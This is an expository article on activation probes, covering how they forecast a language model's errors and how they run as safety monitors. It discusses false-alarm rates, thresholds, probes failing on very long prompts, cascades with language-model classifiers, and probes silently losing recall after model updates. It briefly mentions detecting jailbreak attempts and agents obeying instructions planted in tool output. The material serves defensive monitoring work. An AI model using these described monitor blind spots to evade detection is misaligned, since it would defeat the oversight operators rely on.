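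The developer should therefore treat the feature's name as a guess, write it down as a definition, have someone who cannot see the feature label new texts, and measure how well the feature predicts those labels. The new texts should include cases that the name covers but the original examples did not, such as other languages or other wordings. The "living room" feature would have passed a test that used only English sentences, however many there were. Comparing the feature with a plain probe fitted on part of the new labels will then show whether the feature is still worth keeping as a detector or was useful only for suggesting the label.

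## Predicting and diagnosing a model's errors

A company that runs a support model would want to know which answers will be wrong, preferably before a customer reads them. A probe for this uses the correctness of the model's own answer as its label. Wrong answers are more common with hard questions, long prompts, obscure subjects and low confidence, so the probe can predict the label well by detecting any of these.

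### Forecasts from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA. They stored the activation at the last token of each question and took the difference between the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the mean for questions it got wrong. They then applied the resulting direction unchanged to other datasets.

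They compared it with two baselines. An "assessor" is a logistic regression that predicts the same outcomes from a separate model's embedding of the question, so it has no access to the activations. The other baseline is the confidence that the model states when asked for a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models:

| Test questions | Trivia direction | Assessor | Stated confidence |
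|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 | 0.502–0.643 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 | 0.499–0.637 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 | 0.500–0.758 |
| Simple sums | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 | 0.499–0.913 |
| Olympic medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 | 0.500–0.665 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 | 0.503–0.598 |

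On trivia, the assessor was a better predictor than the direction for five of the six models, so the question's content was enough to predict most of what the activations predicted. The direction transferred much better to new subjects, which is the best evidence that it captures something other than the topic. But on simple sums, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence was a better predictor than the direction (0.913 against 0.835), and the assessor was better than the direction for Qwen on medals.

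No predictor trained on trivia worked on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps of arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness lie along different directions, but the trivia direction worked well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic alone can't explain the failure. The models also solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that they wrote out little or no working. Probes fitted on GSM8K itself predicted success there reasonably well, so the activations do contain information about success on these problems that the trivia direction doesn't capture.

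Some models answered "I don't know" despite instructions to give an answer. These replies counted as wrong and had the lowest scores, so the probe partly predicts whether the model will decline to answer, as with Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" label.

### Removing the effect of length

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* predicts whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model will solve a programming task on its first attempt. The model solved 40% of the 444 tasks, which came from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token reached an AUROC of 0.881, but the prompt's token count alone reached 0.657.

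To find out how much the probe owes to length, the study regresses length out of the activations. For each coordinate d and a prompt of L tokens, it fits a straight line on the training tasks and keeps only the remainder:

r_d = h_d − (a_d + b_d L).

For each coordinate, the study fits a line, a + b × (number of tokens), and gives the probe only the remainder, which is the actual value minus the line's prediction. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.01, the line predicts 3.2 for a 300-token prompt, so the probe receives 0.3 when the actual value is 3.5. The study fits new lines for each of its 50 splits, using only the training tasks, and applies them to the test tasks. A probe on the remainders still reached 0.842.

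Regressing out length removes only its linear effect. A nonlinear effect could remain, although three nonlinear models that predicted success from length did no better than 0.657. If harder tasks have longer descriptions, the correction also removes some real information about difficulty.

Length is also a weak substitute for the full text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark with other models and predicted whether at least one of five attempts would succeed. For two Qwen models built for programming, the probe scored 0.91 and 0.90, while a classifier using word statistics scored 0.86 and 0.84. For a DeepSeek model, the word classifier scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. The 0.842 therefore rules out prompt length as the main explanation, but it does not show how well the text of the task description could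 have predicted the outcome.

### Difficulty and competence

A probe could predict a model's errors by detecting how hard questions are in general, without detecting anything about that model's competence. It should then predict other models' errors about as well. A probe that does detect competence should be most accurate for the model whose activations it uses, particularly on questions that are unusually easy or hard for that model.

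Lugoloobi and colleagues separated the two with about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, for which students' results provide a difficulty score. They fitted one probe to predict that score and another to predict the model's own success rate, the share of its sampled answers that were correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, which has three settings for how much it reasons, the rank correlations (where 1 is a perfect ordering) were:

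| Reasoning | Students' difficulty, probe | Students' difficulty, word statistics | Own success, probe | Own success, word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The activations predict what students find hard much better than what the model will get right. Still, the probe for the model's success predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did at every setting, so it picks up more than difficulty for students.

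The gap between the two probes is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rates from five answers per problem, which allows only six possible values. When a model solves nearly every problem, most problems tie at the highest value, so no probe can rank the problems well by these estimates.

More reasoning also made success harder to predict on a mixture of other mathematics problems. The model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% between the low and high reasoning settings, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may have become nonlinear. The prompt may also become less informative when more of the outcome depends on what the model writes afterwards.

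The distinction hardly matters for some uses, such as choosing which model should handle a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues used one probe per model to send each problem to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the best model's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. A plain estimate of difficulty would already help with this choice, because easy problems can go to cheap models.

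Confidence may also explain why a probe can predict a model's errors. In *Probing Network Decisions*, Joung, Lee and Choi (2025) trained probes to predict the mistakes of image classifiers. The classifier's highest class probability was significantly lower on the images that the probes marked as mistakes. The baselines for such probes should therefore include the model's own output probabilities.

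### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty fixed. The activations must come from after the model starts writing, because both answers share the same prompt. Kirin (2026) made this comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The questions were small logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

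The probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. It predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 when using the probabilities of the tokens the model had chosen. But predictions based only on the lengths of the required proof and the prompt reached 0.686.

Kirin then tested 1,164 new questions with a stronger baseline, which combined token probabilities with six facts about each question. The baseline scored 0.681, the activations 0.683, and the two together 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Readers of the visible text also did about as well as the probe across questions. On the original questions, a language model fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens scored 0.770, but this fell to 0.523 when Kirin changed which of the model's stated answers counted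 as final.

Some signal remained within questions. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs from the new questions (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. However, the fine-tuned reader reached 72% and a classifier using word statistics reached 75%, so this signal is also in the text.

The probe also seems to detect mostly how soon an answer reaches its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs of right and wrong answers, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the others. The early tokens may show that the model is rushing, which is useful but much narrower than a general signal of error. On GSM8K, the probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs, with an interval that includes chance, and the result for a second version of the model was equally unclear.

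### Before and after the answer

A probe at the end of the prompt gives every answer to a question the same score, which limits how well it can predict errors if the model samples its answers at random. Suppose the model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A probe that separated the two halves perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.81, because some wrong answers come from the easy half and some right ones from the hard half. A probe at the end of the answer doesn't have this limit, because the activation it uses depends on what the model wrote.

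The earlier probe can save the computation spent on an answer that would fail. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses both positions. It uses one probe on the prompt to decide whether to attempt a quick answer, and another on the finished answer to decide whether to accept it or have the model reason at length. With a 4-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions, quick answers were 78.8% correct and took 9.8 seconds, while reasoning every time gave 86.2% in 81 seconds. The combined policy gave 85.7% in 33 seconds. The model was first fine-tuned to make the activations at both positions predict correctness. The results therefore show how useful the two positions can be made, but not what an unmodified model contains.

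"Before the answer" also needs a careful definition. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) calls a detector "to-be-generated" if it runs before any of the answer exists. In an earlier test, Kirin cut the text at the line marked "final answer". However, 56% of the gradable answers to one set of questions had already stated the correct conclusion above that line, so a probe there may be checking an existing answer instead of predicting one.

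### Finding the false words in a long answer

Early work on probes that run after the answer was concerned with which token to use. Alkiek and colleagues summarise work, first released by Orgad and colleagues in 2024, which found that the signal was concentrated in the answer's tokens and that such probes transferred poorly between datasets. A reply of several paragraphs mixes right and wrong statements, so one score for the whole reply isn't much help.

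*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) looks for hallucinated entities, such as invented names, dates and citations, by scoring every token as the model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in a model's reply and labelled it as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information.

Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be confined to "02". The training loss therefore has two parts:

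(1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ ℓ(yₛ, maxᵢ pᵢ).

Here ℓ is the log loss, the first sum covers all tokens i, and the second covers entities s, using the highest score within each. Tokens inside entities get a weight wᵢ of 10 and all others a weight of 1. Training starts with ω = 0, so that every token counts, and moves to ω = 1, at which point one high-scoring token is enough to flag an entity. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROCs were:

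| Test data | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical replies | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia answers | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Semantic entropy samples several replies and measures how much their meanings differ. The LoRA probe adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers, which changes the activations, so it no longer measures the frozen model. The probes' lead is large on long replies but less reliable on short ones. On trivia, token entropy scored 0.938 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, higher than the linear probe's 0.918.

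In long factual replies, the linear probe found 65% of the hallucinated entities and the LoRA probe found 72%, at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities. In a test where the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a token scored too high, a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

Some of the remaining errors are in the labels. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The researchers also counted entities labelled "not enough information" as hallucinated, so a true but obscure name could be labelled a hallucination, and a probe could score better by detecting obscurity.

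LoRA probes trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on replies written by another, so one labelled dataset can serve several models. The small loss also means that the probes mostly detect whether text is plausible, and depend little on anything internal to the model that wrote it. On long replies, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long replies.

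*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss subtle shifts in the activations and uses a small neural network instead. Comparing such studies requires checking what each one counts. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) computes precision and recall over tokens, so a probe that flags one token of a false five-token name has 20% recall on that name. Obeso and colleagues would count the same name as found.

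### Crossing the probe's answer with the model's

A probe that predicts whether the model will be right can forecast a failure but not explain it. To explain it, the researcher needs a different probe that predicts the right answer. Comparing this probe's answer with the model's then suggests where to look for the cause.

Suppose a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The researcher has fitted a probe on other questions, using the activation at the end of each option and labelling the correct option as positive. The labels must come from the answer key. A probe fitted on the model's own choices would repeat its mistakes, and the comparison would show nothing. For each of the 200 questions, the probe's answer is the option with the highest score. These invented counts show the result:

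| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 130 | 26 | 156 |
| **Probe wrong** | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| **Total** | 144 | 56 | 200 |

Some of the 26 questions that the probe gets right and the model gets wrong may be luck. Picking at random among the three options that the model rejected would get about 19 of the 56 errors right. A text-only classifier is a better comparison. If it got 16 of the errors right, including 9 that the probe also gets right, there would be 17 that only the probe gets right and 7 that only the classifier gets right. McNemar's statistic would then be (17 − 7)²/24 ≈ 4.2, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. In that case, the activations probably contain some answers that the model fails to give, but we couldn't tell for which of the 26 questions.

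Each combination suggests its own faults and tests:

| Probe | Model | Count | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 26 | Information present but not used, or lost at a later layer | Fit new probes at later layers and tokens |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Information missing | Put the needed fact in the prompt |
| Wrong | Right | 14 | The model uses a shortcut, or the probe is too weak | Reorder the options |
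| Right | Right | 130 | None, or a shortcut that both use | Change the suspected cue |

Suppose that new probes near the last layer still find the right answer on 18 of the 26 questions but not on the other 8. On the 18, the information seems to reach the end of the model without determining the output, though an intervention would have to confirm this. On the 8, a later layer may have overwritten the information, or attention may have copied it to another token, so the researcher should search the other positions before concluding that it is lost.

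Suppose the researcher adds the relevant fact to the prompt for each of the 30 questions that both get wrong, and the model then answers 21 correctly. Those 21 errors were probably due to missing knowledge. The other 9 may involve faulty reasoning, confusing wording or a mistake in the answer key.

The probe's failure alone would not have shown that the information was missing, since the probe might have been too weak. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which a probe seems to detect an option the model rejected but actually detects the chosen one and finds the rejected one by elimination. For example, when a model gets a two-option question wrong, the right answer is always the option it didn't choose, so a probe fitted only on such questions could score perfectly by reading the choice and reversing it.

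Suppose the researcher reorders the options on the 14 questions that only the model got right, and the model stays right on 9 and changes its answer on 5. The probe was probably too weak to get the 9 right, and the model's original answers to the other 5 depended on the order. Suppose also that the correct option was the longest in 80 of the other 130 questions the model got right, and that the model fails on 22 of these 80 once the researcher lengthens a wrong option. Then 27 of the model's 144 correct answers depended on order or length. Some answers might change after any edit, so the researcher should also make harmless edits, such as lengthening the correct option, and count how many answers change.

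### Choosing an option and naming its letter

On a multiple-choice question, a model can internally represent the correct answer, such as "white", and still print the wrong letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for separate steps of choosing an option and matching it to its letter. They tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions and a set of simple colour questions. They fitted probes to predict the winning option at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (", just before the model prints a letter.

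In ordinary prompts the first option is always A, so we can't tell from the probe's score whether it reads the option or the letter. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, left the options in place, and tested the same probes again. At the line break, the middle layers still predicted the position of the winning option, but no layer predicted its new letter. Just before the answer, late layers predicted the letter almost perfectly but no longer predicted the position. The models seem to choose an option before finding its letter.

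They then replaced the activations the probe reads with those from a prompt that had a different answer. Doing this at the line break had almost no effect on the printed letter, while doing it at the opening bracket had a large effect. A probe that worked well at the line break could therefore have led a researcher to intervene in the wrong place.

The scores at the end of each option did affect which letter the model preferred. When Wong and colleagues copied these scores so that a different option looked correct, the preference for that option's letter moved 75% to 87% of the way to its value in the other prompt for Llama, and 38% to 45% for Qwen. Copying them to the option with the same text had almost no effect in three of four tests. In the fourth, on Llama, it moved the preference by 28% in the opposite direction. Wong and colleagues suggest that this part of the activation is tied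 to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the model outputs the letter of whichever option scores highest, and the option with the same text already looked correct, so the copy had little to change. By itself, this doesn't explain the movement in the opposite direction in Llama.

The study describes how the models normally answer and doesn't count how many errors arise at each step. It also describes the labels sometimes as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model selects. These almost always match for a model that rarely errs, but they differ on the questions it gets wrong, which are the ones a diagnosis has to explain.

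To diagnose errors with this method, a developer could repeat the 18 questions on which the right answer was still present in the last layers, asking the model to write out the option instead of its letter. If most of the errors disappear, the model had the knowledge but failed to match options to letters. Changing the answer format would then help more than training the model on more facts.

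## Running a probe as a monitor

A probe used as a monitor has to assess each request as it arrives, often before the model has replied, whereas diagnosis is done on errors that have already happened. For monitoring, good predictions on new traffic matter more than explaining what information the probe detects or whether the model uses it. Confounders still matter because they can make those predictions fail when the users change.

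### Cost and the high-stakes probes

The main attraction of a probe is that it adds little computation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* (2026) describes activations as intermediate results that a model normally uses and then discards. A linear probe on 4,000 coordinates adds about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or two million times as many. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes detected attempts to get around a model's safety training about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

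The main reason to monitor activations rather than text is to save compute. Gao (2026) notes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a perfect text classifier could match any probe, because a frozen model's activations contain no information beyond its input text.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* measures how much accuracy is lost in exchange for this saving. An interaction counts as high-stakes if the model's output could have serious consequences, as with medical or investment advice. The researchers had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write requests for each in varied tones, lengths and languages, because asking for requests directly produced examples that could be classified from a few telling words. They fitted probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about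 mental health. The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. A probe that used only the last token consistently performed badly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

They compared the probes with two kinds of language-model monitor. A prompted monitor received the request and two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and one low-stakes, and its score depended on which continuation was more probable. A fine-tuned monitor had a classifier in place of its output layer and was trained on the same synthetic requests as the probes. By AUROC, the probes outperformed all the 1-billion-parameter monitors and both versions of Gemma-3-12B. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters outperformed the probes but needed about a million times as much computation. This figure excludes the computation that produces the activations, so it applies only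 when the company is already running the model that the probe was built for.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor found 55%. The researchers conclude that neither should act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned monitors might also have improved with these extra examples, but the researchers did not test this. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

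### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a probe finds 90% of the harmful ones with a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 harmful requests and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after a second check | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |

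Fewer than 1% of the probe's flags are correct, even though the probe is very good. If the company blocked every flagged request, it would turn away about 111 harmless users for each harmful one.

The second check in the last row keeps 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises the harmful share to about 46%, and the two steps together find 85.5% of the harmful requests. But the second check receives only the harmless requests that the probe flagged, and these are probably harder to classify than average. If the check kept 10% of them, about 1,000 would remain, and the harmful share would be 8%. A company should therefore measure the second check's error rate on requests that the probe has flagged, because its error rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower.

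AUROC does not show this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare harmful requests are. It also averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor for rare events can only use thresholds with few false alarms. Two probes with the same AUROC can differ greatly there:

- If the scores of harmful and harmless requests are both normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of 50% at a 1% false-alarm rate.
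- If 90% of harmful requests score above every harmless one and the other 10% score just like harmless ones, the AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but the recall at 1% false alarms is about 90%.

If its scores were normally distributed, the probe in the table would need an AUROC of about 0.995. Studies of monitors therefore report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

Gao tested this on several datasets. On the high-stakes data, a monitor that combined activations with word statistics had an AUROC of 0.957, but it found only 64% of the high-stakes inputs with a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms. This was partly because the threshold was stricter than it needed to be, flagging only 0.7% of the harmless test inputs. Gao also tried to predict whether an agent, a model that uses tools, would carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922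 over single attempts but found none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt went wrong. Although the AUROC was measured over attempts rather than cases, an operator could not have foreseen this failure from the AUROC alone.

Choosing a probe by AUROC can mean picking the worse monitor. When Gao trained a refusal-prediction probe to rank well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% false-alarm setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a version aimed at a 5% false-alarm rate made recall worse.

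### Short requests in very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built their cyberattack probes for prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. Detecting cyberattack prompts is difficult because prompts from legitimate security work look similar. For example, a student or a security engineer may ask how the 2017 Equifax breach happened.

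Long prompts were a major obstacle. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and storing and loading their activations made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They tested the probes on prompts filled with code. The prompts in the harmless set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

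Averaging over so many tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. An attention probe should cope better because it can give the relevant tokens more weight, but its weights must sum to 1 over the whole prompt, so the relevant tokens' share shrinks as ordinary tokens are added. If 100 relevant tokens each get 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, they receive 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt.

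Two other designs avoid this dilution. Both first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, which gives yⱼ. MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned vectors vₖ and adds the results. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest:

MultiMax: s = Σₖ maxⱼ vₖᵀyⱼ

rolling attention: s = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼ vᵀyⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t.

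The second formula is for one pair of attention vectors, and the probe uses ten. Because the weights compete only within a window, text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute them. The error rates on the test data, in per cent, were:

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed |
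|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 1.05 | 11.41 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.07 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 4.70 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 6.71 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.04 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 14.09 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 |

The averaged linear probe missed almost every harmful long prompt but found 86% of the harmful short ones, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed the failure. In these results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed 88% of the harmful ones. This fits the dilution explanation better than Kramár and colleagues' claim that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

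MultiMax scores instead tend to rise with prompt length, because they depend on a maximum over tokens. A version with 20 vectors flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for their further experiments, removes some of this noise by averaging over ten tokens. It still missed 26% of harmful multi-turn conversations, compared with 14% for Flash, so a monitor also has to handle differences between training data and real traffic other than length.

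### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A cascade runs the probe on every prompt and a more expensive classifier on a small share of them. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Some cascades that did better than Flash cost about a fiftieth as much to run. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

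The high-stakes study instead treated the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median as doubtful. It sent these to a second monitor and averaged the two scores. Using a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor on 40% of inputs this way worked as well as using it on all of them. Even a small monitor that performed worse than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

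The median was a sensible choice there because half of the test inputs were high-stakes. On live traffic with 100 harmful requests in a million, an input near the median is almost certainly harmless, so this rule would use the whole budget on ordinary requests. The doubtful region would instead be among the highest scores.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar system from Anthropic, a cascade whose first stage is a linear probe and whose second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic tried it in shadow deployment, running it on real traffic without letting its decisions affect users, which is a good way to measure false alarms before they cause harm. Anthropic also found that the probe and the separate classifier detected different cases, and it expects probes to be harder to fool than classifiers that see only text. Both probes and language-model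 classifiers are still vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold should reflect how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing harmful ones and 2 for flagging harmless security questions. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed harmful prompts. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and the rest are ordinary, those rates amount to 9,999 false alarms and 10 missed requests, so under these weights one missed request is about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. A company can do this calculation for its expected traffic to check whether the weights are what it wants.

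A simpler approach is to fix the false-alarm rate and take whatever recall results. The company scores a set of harmless requests and places the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it. This needs no harmful examples, which are usually scarce, but it does need enough harmless ones. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless requests. If the true false-alarm rate at some score is α, the chance that all m requests fall below that score is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than α, we need

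(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05.

Gao calculates that this takes at least 59 requests for α = 5% and 299 for α = 1%. Using only the minimum number places the threshold so high that recall may suffer. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 independent harmless cases for this step, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms. This should not count as a false-alarm rate of zero.

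The requests must also resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. In Gao's test with agents, thresholds that should have kept the false alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases.

Finally, the company has to decide what the rate applies to. If a probe checks an agent after each of n steps, with a false-alarm rate p per step and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm during a harmless task is

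1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless 10-step tasks and 64% of 20-step tasks. Real errors within a task are usually related, so the true figure may be lower, and it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone. Recording the highest score in each harmless task and setting the threshold from those scores solves this problem.

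### Retesting after a model update

A probe depends on the model whose activations it was fitted on, and companies update their models often. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes for four labels on two models, changed the models in twelve ways, and ran the old probes on the new activations. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes related to refusal were the least.

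New probes fitted on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there and the old probes were mainly reading the wrong direction. This suggests a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through both models, fits a matrix A that maps each new activation h to an approximation of the old one, and applies the old probe to Ah. The repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it, but by a lenient standard under which an AUROC just above 0.70 could count as a success.

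Refitting does not always restore a probe so completely. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through further training on programming tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each stage still fell to 0.792.

Checking AUROC after an update is not enough, because the update can change how many requests the threshold flags without changing how the probe ranks them. Suppose harmless requests have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, harmful or harmless, the AUROC stays the same but the threshold now flags 9% of harmless requests.

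Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same thing in real models. They compared 18 combinations of update and dataset, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten combinations and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would not have marked any of the 18 probes as out of date. The worst case involved replacing a base model with its instruction-trained version, a larger change than most updates to a deployed product. However, some updates between two instruction-trained versions also caused failures.

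The repair takes little work. The company keeps the harmless requests it used to set the threshold, runs them through the new model, and sets the threshold again. In the first group of nine comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Recall needs a separate test on labelled harmful requests, because it can't be measured on harmless ones.

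After any fine-tuning, a sensible routine would be to rescore both stored sets, reset the threshold, and try realignment or refitting if recall is still too low. Duan considers quick spot checks sufficient after quantization.

### When the probe stays silent

In the example with a million requests, 10 of the 989,911 requests the probe doesn't flag are harmful. An unflagged request therefore has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a request the probe hasn't checked. That is roughly ten times less likely, but the chance is low mainly because harmful requests are rare. With a recall of 43%, as in the high-stakes study, the chance for an unflagged request would be about 1 in 17,000.

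These figures also assume that the recall measured in testing still holds. The averaged linear probe for Gemini missed nearly every harmful long prompt, so when it raised no alarm on a long prompt, that was almost no evidence that the prompt was harmless. The absence of an alarm is also evidence only about the label the probe was trained on. A conversation that a cyberattack probe doesn't flag may still be unsafe in other ways.

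A drop in the number of alarms is just as ambiguous. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, its false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level, and its recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who watched only the alarms might have taken the drop in false ones for an improvement.

The company can test the probe by regularly running known harmful requests through the whole system, in the lengths and formats its users send, and counting how many raise an alarm. Checking a random sample of unflagged requests by hand would hardly help. With 10 harmful requests among 989,911, a sample of 1,000 would contain one only about 1% of the time, so the check would usually find none whether the probe works well or has stopped working.
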